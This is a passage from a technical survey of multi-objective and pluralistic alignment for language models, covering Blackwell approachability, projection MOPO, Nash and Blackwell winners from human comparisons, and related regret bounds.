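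Zilberstein and colleagues therefore try to make the weights themselves accurate. If the true and estimated weight vectors, each scaled to length one, are at most ε apart, then switching between them changes the weighted sum of any outcome vector of length one or less by at most ε. Choosing by the estimate therefore gives a regret of at most 2ε on any menu of such outcomes. They also show that if the menu contains every non-negative vector of length one, the regret equals half the squared distance between the two scaled weight vectors, so low regret on that menu requires accurate weights.

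Each new version of a chat assistant's model brings a new set of options. A developer who stops asking questions about the weights as soon as the current model's regret is low may have to start again with the next model. Weights tuned by trial and error until a particular model behaves well may also have to be retuned.

### Recovering the frontier from noisy comparisons

The seven-question calculation fails when answers are noisy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person who slightly prefers one outcome chooses it only slightly more than half the time, so detecting a gap of size g takes about 1/g² answers. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) bounds the number of comparisons needed to learn an approximate frontier from such answers. It assumes that people apply hidden weights to a vector of rewards, and that the compared options differ in all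 d directions by bounded amounts. Reaching error ε then takes at least order d/ε² comparisons, and order d · log(1/δ)/ε² are enough to succeed with probability 1 − δ. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, whereas with reliable answers it would take only a few more.

However, this recovery is weaker than it sounds. Cherukuri and Lala's proof sketch fits the hidden weights by logistic regression on the differences between reward vectors, so it needs those vectors as inputs. Their theorem also measures error only by weighted sums, using weights within the estimated range. If we have learned that everyone weights helpfulness and harmlessness equally, then A and B both score 0.5 and C scores 0.45. A list containing only A would then count as approximating the whole frontier with an error of 0.05, although it omits the refusal and the partial answer.

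Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, try to learn the reward vectors themselves from people's comparisons of two options, without assuming that people weigh the objectives before answering. A person can prefer the first option, prefer the second, call them equivalent or call them incomparable. An answer of "incomparable" is informative because it suggests that each option is better on some objective.

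Let δ be the vector of differences between the two options' rewards. The model gives each answer a score:

- first option better: half the sum of the differences
- second option better: minus half the sum
- equivalent: a constant α
- incomparable: γ · √d · (standard deviation of the differences) + β

The probability of each answer is proportional to e raised to its score. In an example with two objectives, α is 0.5, β is 0 and γ is 0.5. If the first option is 5 points better on both objectives, the person prefers it 98% of the time. If it is 5 points better on one and 5 points worse on the other, the person calls the options incomparable 90% of the time.

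Drago and colleagues assume that the number of objectives is known, that each reward is a linear function of k known features, and that rewards and parameters are bounded. With N independent comparisons, the best-fitting model's error in predicting the answers, measured by KL divergence, is at most of order d^(3/2) · k / √N, ignoring logarithms and the sizes of the rewards and parameters. But training may not find the best-fitting model, because the loss for the answer "incomparable" is non-convex. This loss must be low at both extremes and high in between, since people call A and B incomparable in either order but call two copies of A equivalent. Drago and colleagues prove that every model that behaves sensibly in these cases has a non-convex loss. If training stops at a local optimum, their error bound gains a term that grows with the share of incomparable pairs, and more data does not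 remove it. For two objectives, they give a method that finds the global optimum.

Even perfect predictions would not fully determine the rewards, because the four scores depend only on the sum and spread of the differences. With two objectives, we can't tell which is which, so someone has to look at examples to decide which one is helpfulness. With three or more, we can rotate the reward vectors around the direction in which all objectives rise equally without changing any prediction, so infinitely many sets of rewards fit the data equally well.

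We also know the spread only up to a scale factor, which can narrow the range of compromises we recover. If the learned rewards understate the spread by half, putting all the weight on the first objective has the same effect as true weights of (0.75, 0.25). With two objectives, every policy we find is still optimal for some weighted sum of the true rewards, but we may miss policies that suit people with more extreme preferences.

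With three objectives, the guarantee of Pareto optimality covers only weights fairly close to equal. If the second and third objectives share the remaining weight equally, the first can have a weight of up to two thirds. Beyond that, another policy may beat the chosen one on every objective, by up to a quarter of the largest range of any objective. We also can't tell which true compromise a given set of weights produces, because we don't know the rotation. For more than three objectives, Drago and colleagues say their guarantees become vacuous, except that we can always recover the best policy for equal weights.

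They suspect that four possible answers don't carry enough information to separate many objectives. A developer can avoid the ambiguity by asking about each objective separately, as Dai and colleagues did.

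## Can a learner steer its average rewards into an acceptable region?

A developer who can't name the right weights may still be able to say which results would be acceptable, for example an average of at least 0.45 on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The value vectors that meet this requirement form a target set. The learner must choose its weights each round so that its average rewards end up in that set.

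David Blackwell's *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956) shows when a learner can steer its average rewards into an acceptable region, even if an opponent is trying to prevent it.

### Blackwell's theorem

Two players play a game repeatedly. In each round, both choose an action, possibly at random, and their actions determine a vector of payoffs. A target set is approachable if the first player has a strategy that brings the average payoff vector as close to the set as we like, whatever the second player does.

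When the payoff is a single number, the minimax theorem makes such questions easy. If a player could average at least c against any opponent whose strategy they knew in advance, they can also guarantee an average of c with one fixed strategy, without that knowledge. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) gives a simple example in which this fails for vectors. The player picks x between 0 and 1, the opponent picks y, and the payoff is (x, y). The target is the diagonal, where x = y. A player who knew y could copy it, but no fixed x equals every possible y.

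The player can solve the problem when the game is repeated. Copying the opponent's previous number each round keeps the totals of x and y within 1 of each other, so after T rounds the averages differ by at most 1/T.

By Blackwell's theorem, a closed convex target set is approachable exactly when, for each strategy of the opponent, the player has some response whose expected payoff lies in the set. The player only needs to see the opponent's past actions, not know the opponent's strategy in advance.

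An equivalent condition is easier to turn into an algorithm. The target set is approachable exactly when, for every half-space that contains it, the player has one strategy that keeps the expected payoff in that half-space against any opponent. A half-space is everything on one side of a straight line, or of a hyperplane if there are more than two objectives. The expected payoff is in the half-space when a weighted sum of its components is large enough, so the ordinary minimax theorem applies, and if the player has a good response to each opponent strategy, then one strategy works against all of them. Conversely, if some opponent strategy has no good response, the expected payoffs available against it form a convex set that doesn't meet the target. A line then separates the two sets, and the player cannot stay on the target's side of it against that opponent strategy.

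The opponent matters if a developer doesn't control which prompts users send. In the earlier example with two prompts, the full answer scored (1, 0) on the first prompt and (1, 0.6) on the more innocent one, and a refusal scored (0, 1) on both. If the prompts are equally common, a model can average at least 0.55 on both objectives, for instance by answering the innocent prompt every time and the first prompt half the time, which gives (0.75, 0.55). But users who send only the first prompt can prevent the model from reaching this target, because its two averages then add up to at most 1. A target of 0.5 on both is approachable whichever prompts they send.

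### The projection algorithm

Blackwell's proof also gives the strategy. After each round, the player does the following:

1. Find the point of the target set nearest to the average payoff so far. This point is the projection of the average.
2. Subtract the average from its projection. The result is the gap, and its entries serve as weights on the objectives.
3. Choose the strategy that guarantees the largest weighted sum with these weights.
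4. Play it, update the average and start again.

If more of each reward is always acceptable, no entry of the gap is negative, and we can divide the entries by their total to get an ordinary weight vector. If there is no opponent, the learner just maximises a weighted sum in the third step.

In the three-reply example with a target of at least 0.45 on both objectives, a learner that starts with A, the full answer, has an average reward of (1, 0). The nearest acceptable point is (1, 0.45), so the gap is (0, 0.45) and all the weight goes to harmlessness. The learner then gives B, the refusal, and the average becomes (0.5, 0.5), inside the target set.

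Once its average is in the acceptable region, the learner may give any response. If it gives A again, the average moves to (0.67, 0.33), which falls short on harmlessness, and giving B brings it back. A learner that gives A whenever its average is acceptable ends up near (0.55, 0.45), while one that gives B instead ends up near (0.45, 0.55). Both results satisfy the theorem's guarantee, so a developer who cares about the difference has to choose a smaller target set.

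Reply C, the partial answer, scores (0.45, 0.45), so always giving C would meet the target with every reply. But no weights select C, so the algorithm never gives it while the average is outside the target. Instead, it reaches an acceptable average through a sequence of replies that each miss the target.

### Why the distance falls like 1/√T

Let v̄_t be the average payoff vector after t rounds, p_t its projection onto the target set and D_t the distance between them. The next payoff v_{t+1} has a weight of 1/(t + 1) in the new average. Since p_t is one of the points in the target set, D_{t+1} is at most the distance from the new average to p_t. Expanding the square of that distance gives

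(t + 1)² D_{t+1}² ≤ t² D_t² + 2t (v̄_t − p_t) · (v_{t+1} − p_t) + |v_{t+1} − p_t|².

The algorithm chooses its strategy so that the middle term is zero or negative, which means that the new payoff is on the target's side of the line through p_t. If R is the largest possible distance between a payoff and a projection, the last term is at most R². So each round adds at most R² to t²D_t². After T rounds T²D_T² is at most TR², and therefore

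D_T ≤ R / √T.

With two rewards between 0 and 1 and the target above, R is at most 1.42, so the distance is at most 0.14 after 100 rounds and 0.014 after 10,000. If the strategies are random, the middle term is zero or negative only on average, but the effect of chance on the average payoff shrinks at the same rate as the bound.

The learner often does better than the bound guarantees, as in our example, where it reached the target after two rounds. The bound must hold even against an opponent who always pushes the average at right angles to the gap, so that no round offsets the error from earlier ones.

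### When the target is out of reach

If the target is at least 0.6 on both objectives, no policy in the three-reply example can meet it, because the two averages never add up to more than 1. The nearest achievable point is (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.1 short on each objective and a straight-line distance of about 0.14 from the target. The algorithm's average still settles at this point. It gives A and then B, which leaves a gap of (0.1, 0.1). A and B then tie because the weights are equal, but whichever it gives, the next gap favours the other.

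Enlarging the target shows why this works in general. If the best achievable distance from the target is δ, then the set of all points within δ of the target is reachable. From any point outside this larger set, the direction to it is the same as the direction to the original target, so the learner follows the right weights without knowing δ. Its distance from the original target is therefore at most δ plus a term of order 1/√T.

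However, the nearest achievable point depends on the rewards' units, just as the result of a weighted sum does. If the helpfulness scores and the helpfulness target are both doubled, the target is still out of reach, but the nearest achievable point, converted back to the original scale, moves to (0.56, 0.44). Developers can ignore the units only if their target is achievable, and they usually don't know beforehand whether it is.

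### Approachability and regret

Blackwell pointed out in the same year that his theorem also yields low regret with a single reward. In this case, the vector has one entry per available action, which records how much more that action would have earned per round than the learner did. Regret is low when no entry stays above zero, so the target set is all vectors without positive entries. Li, Peng and Zhu (2020), in *Blackwell Online Learning for Markov Decision Processes*, show that the projection algorithm then becomes regret matching, which plays each action with probability proportional to its positive regret. If three actions have average regrets of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, the learner plays them with probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0%.

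Abernethy and colleagues proved the converse, that any low-regret algorithm for a certain class of problems can be turned into a method for approaching a target set. In each round, the low-regret algorithm picks weights, searching for the direction in which the average is furthest outside the target, and the player then picks a strategy that does well enough for those weights. If the algorithm's regret is sublinear and the player always has such a strategy, the average cannot stay outside the target indefinitely in any direction. *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability* (2024) examines whether the exact rates also carry over between the two problems.

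A developer therefore doesn't have to get the weights from a projection, which can be slow to compute for a complicated target. The multiplier updates for limits on harm work in much the same way, changing the weights according to the size of the violation.

### Tasks with several steps and an opponent

Every round of Blackwell's game is the same. *Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL* (Yu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) extends his result to Markov games, in which both sides' actions also influence the next state. The learner knows the rewards but has to learn how the states change.

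The algorithm, MOMA, uses the current weights to turn the reward vector into a single number, then computes the strategy that does best in the worst case. Like TchRL, it uses optimistic estimates. After each episode, it updates its counts, average reward vector and weights. It computes the new weights either by projecting the average onto the target set or by taking a gradient step that avoids the projection.

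Suppose there are d objectives, S states, A actions for the learner, B for the opponent and H steps per episode. After K episodes, the distance between the average rewards and the target is, with high probability, at most

δ + constant · √(min{d, S} · d · H⁴ · S · A · B / K),

ignoring logarithms. Here δ is zero if the target is approachable, and the algorithm doesn't need to know it. Both ways of updating the weights have the same bound.

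With 3 objectives, 10 states, 5 actions on each side and 10 steps per episode, each objective can total up to 10 per episode, and reducing the second term to 0.1 takes on the order of 2 billion episodes. Without an opponent, the factor B disappears and a more careful estimate of the uncertainty replaces H⁴ with H³, which reduces the number of episodes to about 45 million. Yu and colleagues show that in this case the dependence on S, A, H and K is the best possible up to logarithms if there are no more objectives than states, though a gap of √d remains. Like the bound for TchRL, this one is only for small tasks.

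The benchmark δ is set by the most damaging opponent, so the guarantee doesn't improve if the actual opponent is mild. A better benchmark would be the best response to what the opponent actually did, but Yu and colleagues reject it because it is computationally intractable even with a single reward.

If there is no opponent, a variant of MOMA can choose among the acceptable points by minimising a convex function. In the three-reply example with a target of 0.45 on both objectives, the variant would approach (0.55, 0.45) if we asked it to maximise helpfulness. Its guarantee requires the boundaries of the target set and the achievable set to cross at an angle. A target of 0.5 on both objectives breaks this condition, because the two sets touch only at (0.5, 0.5), where they share a supporting line. When the boundaries cross at a very narrow angle, a learner can reduce the function's value a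 lot while barely leaving the target set, so the bound on that value is loose.

### Projection MOPO

Xiong and Singh apply the same idea to language models in projection MOPO. The set of achievable value vectors is fixed and convex, and there is no opponent, so projection MOPO uses the easiest case of Blackwell's theory. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, nevertheless counts projection MOPO among the theorem's modern applications.

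The target set contains every non-negative value vector whose weighted power mean is at least some level c. The set is convex because the exponent p is at most 1. At p = 1 it is a half-space, and as p goes to minus infinity it becomes the set of vectors with at least c on every objective, like the 0.45 target above. For values of p in between, the set has a curved boundary.

The method repeats the projection algorithm. It computes the average value vector of the policies so far, projects it onto the target set, and uses the gap between the two as weights for the next policy. Each new policy is found by solving an ordinary KL-penalised problem with a weighted sum of rewards, so Xiong and Singh can pursue a non-linear compromise with tools made for linear ones. Changing p, c or the weights in the power mean changes the target, but a developer who already has a model for each objective can reuse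 those models.

A curved target usually puts some weight on every objective. For example, with p = 0, equal weights and c = 0.45, the product of helpfulness and harmlessness must be at least 0.2025. If the learner starts with A at (1, 0), the nearest acceptable point is about (1.04, 0.20). The gap is (0.04, 0.20), which gives weights of about (0.16, 0.84). The learner still chooses B next if the KL penalty is small, but a larger penalty would give a policy that also takes some account of helpfulness.

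Choosing c is difficult. Suppose we want to maximise the weighted Nash product with weights (0.7, 0.3), whose best achievable value is about 0.54, at (0.7, 0.3). If we set c to exactly this value, the algorithm finds that point. If we set c too high, at 0.8, the achievable point nearest to the target is about (0.79, 0.21), because the nearest point need not be the one with the largest power mean. If c is too low, the algorithm may stop at any of a range of acceptable points. A developer who wants to maximise the power mean therefore has to try several values of c to find the largest one for which the target is reachable.

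### Several groups with different targets

Xiong and Singh also let each group of users have its own target set, with its own weights. They offer two ways to combine the groups.

The first is consensus, where the goal is to find a policy whose value vector lies in every target set. The algorithm projects onto the intersection of these sets and otherwise works as before. Suppose one group wants average helpfulness of at least 0.6 and another wants average harmlessness of at least 0.6. In the three-reply example, no policy reaches the intersection, and the nearest achievable point is (0.5, 0.5), which leaves each group 0.1 below its target.

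But under consensus, a group can gain by exaggerating its request when the target is unreachable, because the algorithm treats an inflated request like any other. If the first group asks for a helpfulness of 0.9 instead of 0.6, the nearest achievable point moves to (0.65, 0.35). The first group gets more helpfulness than an honest request would have given it, and the second group, which has not changed its request, is now 0.25 short.

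The second way is to minimise what Xiong and Singh call malfare, an aggregate of the groups' distances from their own target sets. In the example with both requests at 0.6, every mix of A and B between (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) has a total shortfall of 0.2, so all of them minimise a plain sum equally well. If the aggregate penalises large shortfalls more than proportionally, only (0.5, 0.5) minimises it. A parameter q controls how heavily the aggregate weights the groups furthest from their targets.

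That concentration weakens the guarantee. After T rounds, the malfare bound falls as T^(−1/(2q)), which is the usual 1/√T when q = 1. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds when q = 2 and 64 times as many when q = 3.

### Learning the rewards at the same time

The 1/√T argument assumes the rewards are known. Xiong and Singh prove it without assuming that the target is reachable, so the result is again relative to the best achievable distance. Their main theorems cover the harder case where the rewards must be learned from people's comparisons. As the rounds and data accumulate, the policy's distance from the target approaches the best achievable distance, so the regret is sublinear.

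The constants are very large, however. Theorem 5.1 includes a factor of e^B′, and Theorems 5.4 and 5.5 include factors of e^B and exp(1/β), where B and B′ grow with the range of the rewards and β is the size of the KL penalty. Both e^B at B = 10 and exp(1/β) at β = 0.1 are about 22,000, and at β = 0.05 exp(1/β) is about 485 million. Canceling a factor of 22,000 in a bound of order 1/√T takes about 485 million times as many rounds.

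The Bradley-Terry model plausibly explains the dependence on the range of the rewards. If one reply scores 10 points more than another, people prefer it 99.995% of the time, and with a lead of 11 points, 99.998% of the time. Telling these two cases apart takes a huge number of comparisons. The dependence on β probably reflects how far the optimal policy can move from the reference policy. If β is small, a reply that was extremely rare in the data can become common, and the learner may know little about its reward. The theorems show that the method works in the limit, but a developer can't use them to work out how much data is enough.

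Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, report that the weights in the power mean can also be learned, using a logistic model of which objective a person chooses to give feedback on. Someone who mostly comments on safety receives a larger weight for safety. However, people may comment on whatever is easiest to judge or most obviously wrong in the replies they see, rather than on what they care about most.

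### The tests on Llama-2-7B

Xiong and Singh tested a practical version of projection MOPO on Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. This version uses multi-objective decoding, so it needs almost no further training. They ran it for seven iterations and estimated rewards from 100 samples.

Projection MOPO did not beat simpler methods everywhere. In three of the comparisons with plain multi-objective decoding, projection MOPO scored 0.335, 0.578 and 0.720, while plain decoding scored 0.337, 0.572 and 0.723. These differences are too small to favour either method. If the rewards are about equally easy to improve, the original weights may already give a result close to the target, which would leave the projections little to correct.

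When the goal was to raise the lower of the average rewards for harmlessness and humour, projection MOPO reached 1.097 and Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin-RLHF reached 1.146. That shortfall is fairly small for someone who expects to change the target often, because MaxMin-RLHF has to retrain the model each time. Projection MOPO also lost some of the comparisons involving several groups, where one might have expected its more flexible targets to help most.

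These results provide little evidence about the theorems, because the tested algorithm isn't the one Xiong and Singh analysed. The analysed version averages the value vectors and then computes a direction from the result, whereas the tested version averages the directions. In the three-reply example with a target of 0.45 on both objectives, A gives the direction (0, 1) and B gives (1, 0). Their value vectors average to (0.5, 0.5), which is already acceptable. Their directions also average to (0.5, 0.5), but using that as weights leaves A and B tied.

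Seven rounds are also too few for a tight guarantee, since R/√T is still 0.38 times R and even the basic bound would allow a large miss. The estimates are noisy too, because with 100 samples the standard error of an average reward is a tenth of the reward's standard deviation. The tested version is better understood as a way to adjust decoding weights using measured rewards that takes little computation, and a developer can check whether the resulting model meets the target.

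Someone unsure which target to set could prepare for several. Shapira and colleagues describe an algorithm that builds a small portfolio of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for each of a wide range of power means. People can then compare a few actual policies instead of arguing about the exponent p. This still requires a trustworthy score for each objective, but Blackwell's idea can also be applied to win rates between policies, which gives a solution called the Blackwell winner.

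## What if people's comparisons do not fit any single reward?

The methods so far need a score for each objective, and developers usually get one by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to people's comparisons. The fit can fail completely when people disagree. Suppose three equally large groups of users rank the full answer (A), the refusal (B) and the partial answer (C) as follows:

- Group 1 wants as much detail as possible, and ranks them A, C, B.
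- Group 2 is cautious, and ranks them C, B, A.
- Group 3 thinks a model should either refuse openly or answer properly, and ranks them B, A, C.

If two thirds of users prefer reply A to reply C, two thirds prefer C to B, and two thirds prefer B to A, a reward that agrees with the majority on every pair would need r(A) > r(C) > r(B) > r(A), which is impossible. This cycle is called Condorcet's paradox. If people compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three replies the same score, so a policy trained on it gains no reward by moving away from the reference policy.

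The model can also fail when preferences contain no cycle. If 60% of people prefer A to C and 60% prefer C to B, the model must predict that 69% prefer A to B. If the true figure is 55%, a reward can still rank the replies correctly, but it cannot reproduce all three win rates.

*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) adds that preferences may depend on context. A developer who knows which group each user belongs to can fit one reward per group, as Chakraborty and colleagues do. Otherwise, it may be better to use the win rates directly instead of a reward.

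### A policy that no rival beats

Let P(π, π′) be the probability that a randomly chosen user prefers a reply from π to a reply from π′, with a tie counting as half. Now imagine a game in which one player chooses π to raise this number and the other chooses π′ to lower it. An equilibrium strategy of this game is a von Neumann winner, and it wins or ties at least half the time against every rival. The proof takes two lines:

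1. Whatever π′ is, the first player could copy it and score exactly ½, so min over π′ of max over π of P(π, π′) is at least ½.
2. By the minimax theorem, max over π of min over π′ is the same number, so some π scores at least ½ against every π′.

In the example, the winner gives each reply a third of the time. Any single reply would lose to one of the others by two to one.

Nash learning from human feedback trains language models towards this policy, usually with a KL penalty on both players. The penalty makes the equilibrium π* unique but weakens the guarantee to

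P(π*, π) ≥ ½ + β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

A rival that has moved much further from the reference policy can therefore beat π* more than half the time.

Small errors in the estimated win rates can change which policy wins. Suppose A and B are the only possible replies and an estimated 52% of users prefer A. The unpenalised winner then always gives A, although a slightly different sample might have favoured B. Ahmed and colleagues call this "fragile consensus", and they look for the policy with the best win rate under the worst plausible comparison probabilities. If the true figure could be anything from 46% to 58%, always giving A guarantees a win rate of only 46%, while giving A two thirds of the time and B one third guarantees 47.3%. No policy can guarantee more than 50%, because a rival policy could be identical to it.

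The exact robust problem is hard to solve when there are many replies, so they solve a related game. Apart from a small truncation error, the value of this game never overstates the guarantee. In their summarisation tests, outside language models preferred the robust policy to an ordinary Nash policy in five of six configurations.

### Efficient in rankings, but not in rewards

Social choice theorists call the von Neumann winner a maximal lottery. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) traces the idea to papers from 1965 and 1984. Later work showed that maximal lotteries are Pareto efficient with respect to people's rankings. The reason is that if one rival's reply beat the winner's at least half the time for every user, and more than half the time for some, the rival would win more than half the time on average, which contradicts the guarantee. So the winner never gives a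 reply that everyone ranks below another available reply.

But the winner is not always Pareto optimal in average reward. Suppose each of three equally large groups has its own favourite reply, worth 1 to that group and 0 to the other two. A compromise reply is worth 0.3 to everyone. Two thirds of users prefer the compromise to any given favourite, so the winner always gives the compromise. An equal mix of the three favourites would give every group a higher average reward, 0.33, but it would lose two thirds of its comparisons with the compromise.

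This happens because a win rate measures how many people prefer a reply, not how strongly they prefer it. Someone who would reject a coin flip between A and B may be content with the compromise, since it never leaves anyone with nothing. But a developer who wants a policy on the frontier of average rewards can't assume the von Neumann winner is one.

### When a mixture beats both of its parts

The game above assumes that a mixture's win rate is the average of its parts' win rates. This holds by construction if each user sees one reply drawn from the mixture, but it can fail if people judge the mixture as a whole. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady et al., 2021) gives an example with two driving policies, one built for comfort and one for speed. Overall, 60% of people prefer the comfortable policy. Under the averaging assumption, an even mix of the two would beat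 the comfortable policy 45% of the time, but in the example a majority prefers the mix to each of the two policies.

They explain this by suggesting that people judge by several criteria. The comfortable policy is very slow and the fast one is very uncomfortable, while the mix is acceptable on both criteria. They therefore ask people to compare policies on each criterion separately, and assume that a mix's win rate is the average of its component policies' win rates on each criterion, but not necessarily overall.

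With k criteria, comparing π with π′ gives a list of k win rates, which we can write as the vector P(π, π′). As in Blackwell's theorem on steering average payoffs, someone declares a target set S of acceptable vectors, such as a win rate of at least 40% on both comfort and speed. The Blackwell winner is the policy that solves

minimise over π the maximum over π′ of distance(P(π, π′), S).

It comes as close as possible to the target in its worst comparison. With one criterion and a target of at least half, it is the von Neumann winner.

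With several criteria, even modest targets may be impossible to meet. Suppose A always beats B on helpfulness, B always beats A on harmlessness, and the target is to win at least half of the comparisons on each criterion. A policy that gives A with probability p wins p/2 of the helpfulness comparisons against A and (1 − p)/2 of the harmlessness comparisons against B. If we measure distance from the target by the largest shortfall, the best choice is p = ½, which still falls short by 0.25. In a repeated game, a player could meet the target on average by reacting to the rival's moves, but here the developer has to fix one policy before knowing the rival.

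Fixed weights cannot reproduce this winner. As with average rewards, they select A or B unless the weights are equal, in which case every policy ties. Target sets, however, can do everything that weights can, because for any weights w, the von Neumann winner of the weighted comparison is a Blackwell winner for the target set of all vectors P with w · P at least one half.

If we add the partial answer to this example as reply C, and people always notice which of two replies is more helpful and which is more harmless, C loses every helpfulness comparison with A and every harmlessness comparison with B. The Blackwell winner therefore never gives C, even if C scores 0.99 on both objectives.

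### Computing the winner, and how many comparisons it takes

If the target set is convex, finding the Blackwell winner is a convex problem, so a gradient method cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not the global one. Against a fixed rival, the win rates are linear in the policy's probabilities, so their distance from the target set is a convex function of those probabilities. The Blackwell winner minimizes the largest of these distances over all rivals, and the maximum of convex functions is convex. We need to check only rivals that always give the same reply, because the distance is also convex in the rival's probabilities and a convex function is largest at a corner.

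In practice the win rates come from data. Bhatia and colleagues analyse the simplest method, which replaces each unknown win rate with the observed frequency and solves the problem as if these were exact. With d policies to compare and k criteria, an error of ε takes on the order of

d²k / ε²

random comparisons, ignoring logarithms, when distance is the largest shortfall. This is what one would expect, since there are about d²k/2 unknown win rates. They also prove that no method can do better than this rate for the target of at least half on every criterion, once the number of comparisons exceeds order d⁴k.

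For five policies, five criteria and an error of 0.1, the formula gives 12,500 comparisons, and for 100 policies it gives 5 million. Collecting enough comparisons is manageable when choosing among a few finished models, but a language model can give so many replies that treating each as a separate option would require too many comparisons. A practical method would have to infer most win rates from comparisons of similar replies, which the theorem doesn't cover.

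### Two mixtures and 41 judges

Bhatia and colleagues tested the idea in a driving simulator with five base policies. In the first phase, 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched animations of the policies and compared all ten pairs. For each pair, they said which policy was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to crash, and which they would choose for a ride. A cautious policy beat each of the other four overall, so it was the von Neumann winner. It also won under all nine sets of weights the researchers tried, including the average of the participants' own.

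They fixed two target sets before collecting the data, and these gave two Blackwell winners, R1 and R2. R1 spreads its probability over all five policies. R2 uses an opportunistic policy, which overtakes other cars, 65% of the time and the cautious policy 31% of the time. Both draw a new base policy every 18 time steps, so a viewer sees a single drive that changes style.

In the second phase, 41 people compared the mixtures with the base policies. R2 beat the cautious policy with 66% of the votes (p = 0.03, one-sided). R1 lost to the cautious policy, which 71% preferred. The hypothesis was that at least one mixture would win, which gave it two chances to succeed. Correcting for this doubles the p-value to about 0.06, so the evidence that a Blackwell winner beat the von Neumann winner is suggestive at best.

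We can test the theory more directly with the published tables. For each mixture, we can average its base policies' first-phase win rates against the cautious policy, weighted by how often the mixture uses each one, and compare the result with what people said about the mixture.

| Win rate against the cautious policy | R1 predicted | R1 observed | R2 predicted | R2 observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
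| Overall | 40% | 29% | 42% | 66% |
| Less aggressive | 44% | 22% | 45% | 66% |
| More predictable | 45% | 32% | 44% | 61% |
| Quicker | 47% | 76% | 43% | 44% |
| More conservative | 44% | 20% | 44% | 71% |
| Lower collision risk | 44% | 32% | 45% | 59% |

As Bhatia and colleagues argued, a mixed policy's overall win rate is not the average of its ingredients' win rates. But the same is true of win rates on single criteria, which their method assumes do average. People judged R2 more conservative than the cautious policy, although R2's main ingredient had lost to the cautious policy on that criterion. With 41 judges the standard error is about 8 percentage points, and the two phases may have involved different people, but gaps of more than 20 points are hard to explain by noise. R2 may well be a good way to drive, but its success is weak evidence for the theory used to design it.

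### Games between policies

Some recent methods add more players to the comparison game. In Wu, Huang and colleagues' *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025), the players are policies, typically the current model and earlier versions of it. Each player's objective is its average win rate against the others, minus a KL penalty. In equilibrium, no policy can improve its objective by changing on its own. If all players face the same comparison probabilities, the average policy after T rounds is within order 1/√T of an equilibrium. A version that draws on several sources of preferences did well in tests but has no such guarantee.

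Cai and Zheng point out that the two-player Nash policy is already an equilibrium of this game. The converse also holds when all players use the same policy, because each player then faces copies of its own policy. If no player can gain by switching and there is no penalty, no rival can beat that policy more than half the time, so it is again a von Neumann winner. It is just as efficient in rankings and may waste average reward in the same way. The additional opponents may make training more stable, but they don't produce a better kind of solution.

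Cai and Zheng's game, from January 2026, does change the solution. In it, a model shows each user k replies and the user picks one. A von Neumann winner can do very poorly at this. If 51% of users prefer one reply to every alternative, the von Neumann winner gives that reply every time, so all k replies are the same and the other 49% gain nothing from the extra ones.

Their game has k + 1 players, each of whom chooses a policy and tries to produce a reply that beats all k of the others. It always has an equilibrium in which every player uses the same policy. If we draw k + 1 replies from that policy, the chance that a particular one is strictly the best is at most 1/(k + 1), by symmetry. In equilibrium no other reply would do better against k draws. So k draws from the policy win or tie against any single rival reply with probability at least

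k / (k + 1),

which is 75% for three replies and 90% for nine. Cai and Zheng prove that no method can guarantee more in general. The price is a weaker guarantee for users who see fewer replies. A policy built for nine replies guarantees a win rate of only 10% if the user sees one.

The equilibrium never includes a reply that everyone ranks below another available one, since a player could gain by switching. But the resulting set of replies need not be Pareto optimal. Suppose half of the users want A, half want B, and the model shows two replies. The equilibrium policy draws each reply independently, choosing A or B with probability ½, so both replies are A a quarter of the time and both are B a quarter of the time. Each user therefore finds their favourite 75% of the time, whereas a model that always showed one A and one B would give every user their favourite every time. Cai and Zheng's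 policy draws replies independently because this suits the way developers train and run language models, even though it can produce duplicates. They report no experiments on language models, and assume that the user, or a program acting for them, correctly picks the best reply.

### Games between objectives

The two players' win rates always add up to one, so one player can gain only if the other loses. Every outcome is therefore Pareto optimal for the players, but not necessarily for the users. In games where both players can gain at once, an equilibrium may be bad even for the players, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

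Suppose one team controls a model's helpfulness reward and another controls its harmlessness reward. Each team can leave its reward unchanged or double it to give it more weight in training. If both teams double their rewards, the balance between the two stays the same, but the KL penalty counts for half as much relative to them, so the model exploits errors in both. The table gives invented scores for the resulting model's true helpfulness and harmlessness.

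| | Harmlessness unchanged | Harmlessness doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness unchanged | (3, 3) | (1, 4) |
| Helpfulness doubled | (4, 1) | (2, 2) |

Doubling raises a team's own score by one point whatever the other team does, so the only equilibrium is (2, 2), even though both teams would score higher at (3, 3). A team that always doubles also has zero regret, because no other fixed choice would have scored higher against what the other team did. Players can therefore all have low regret at a unique equilibrium even when another outcome would be better for all of them.

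*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats the objectives as players in a game. Its method, CAGE, steers a frozen language model as it generates text. For each possible next token, every objective j offers an incentive between zero and w_j times its reward, where w_j is the user's weight. The model then chooses token probabilities that maximise the total incentive minus a KL penalty scaled by τ. An objective's payoff is its weighted reward minus the incentive it provides, so it benefits when other objectives provide the incentives instead.

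They prove that the equilibrium policy is unique. Each objective's average regret also goes to zero, but only if the algorithm converges, and they don't prove that it always does. The two teams show that neither result implies Pareto optimality.

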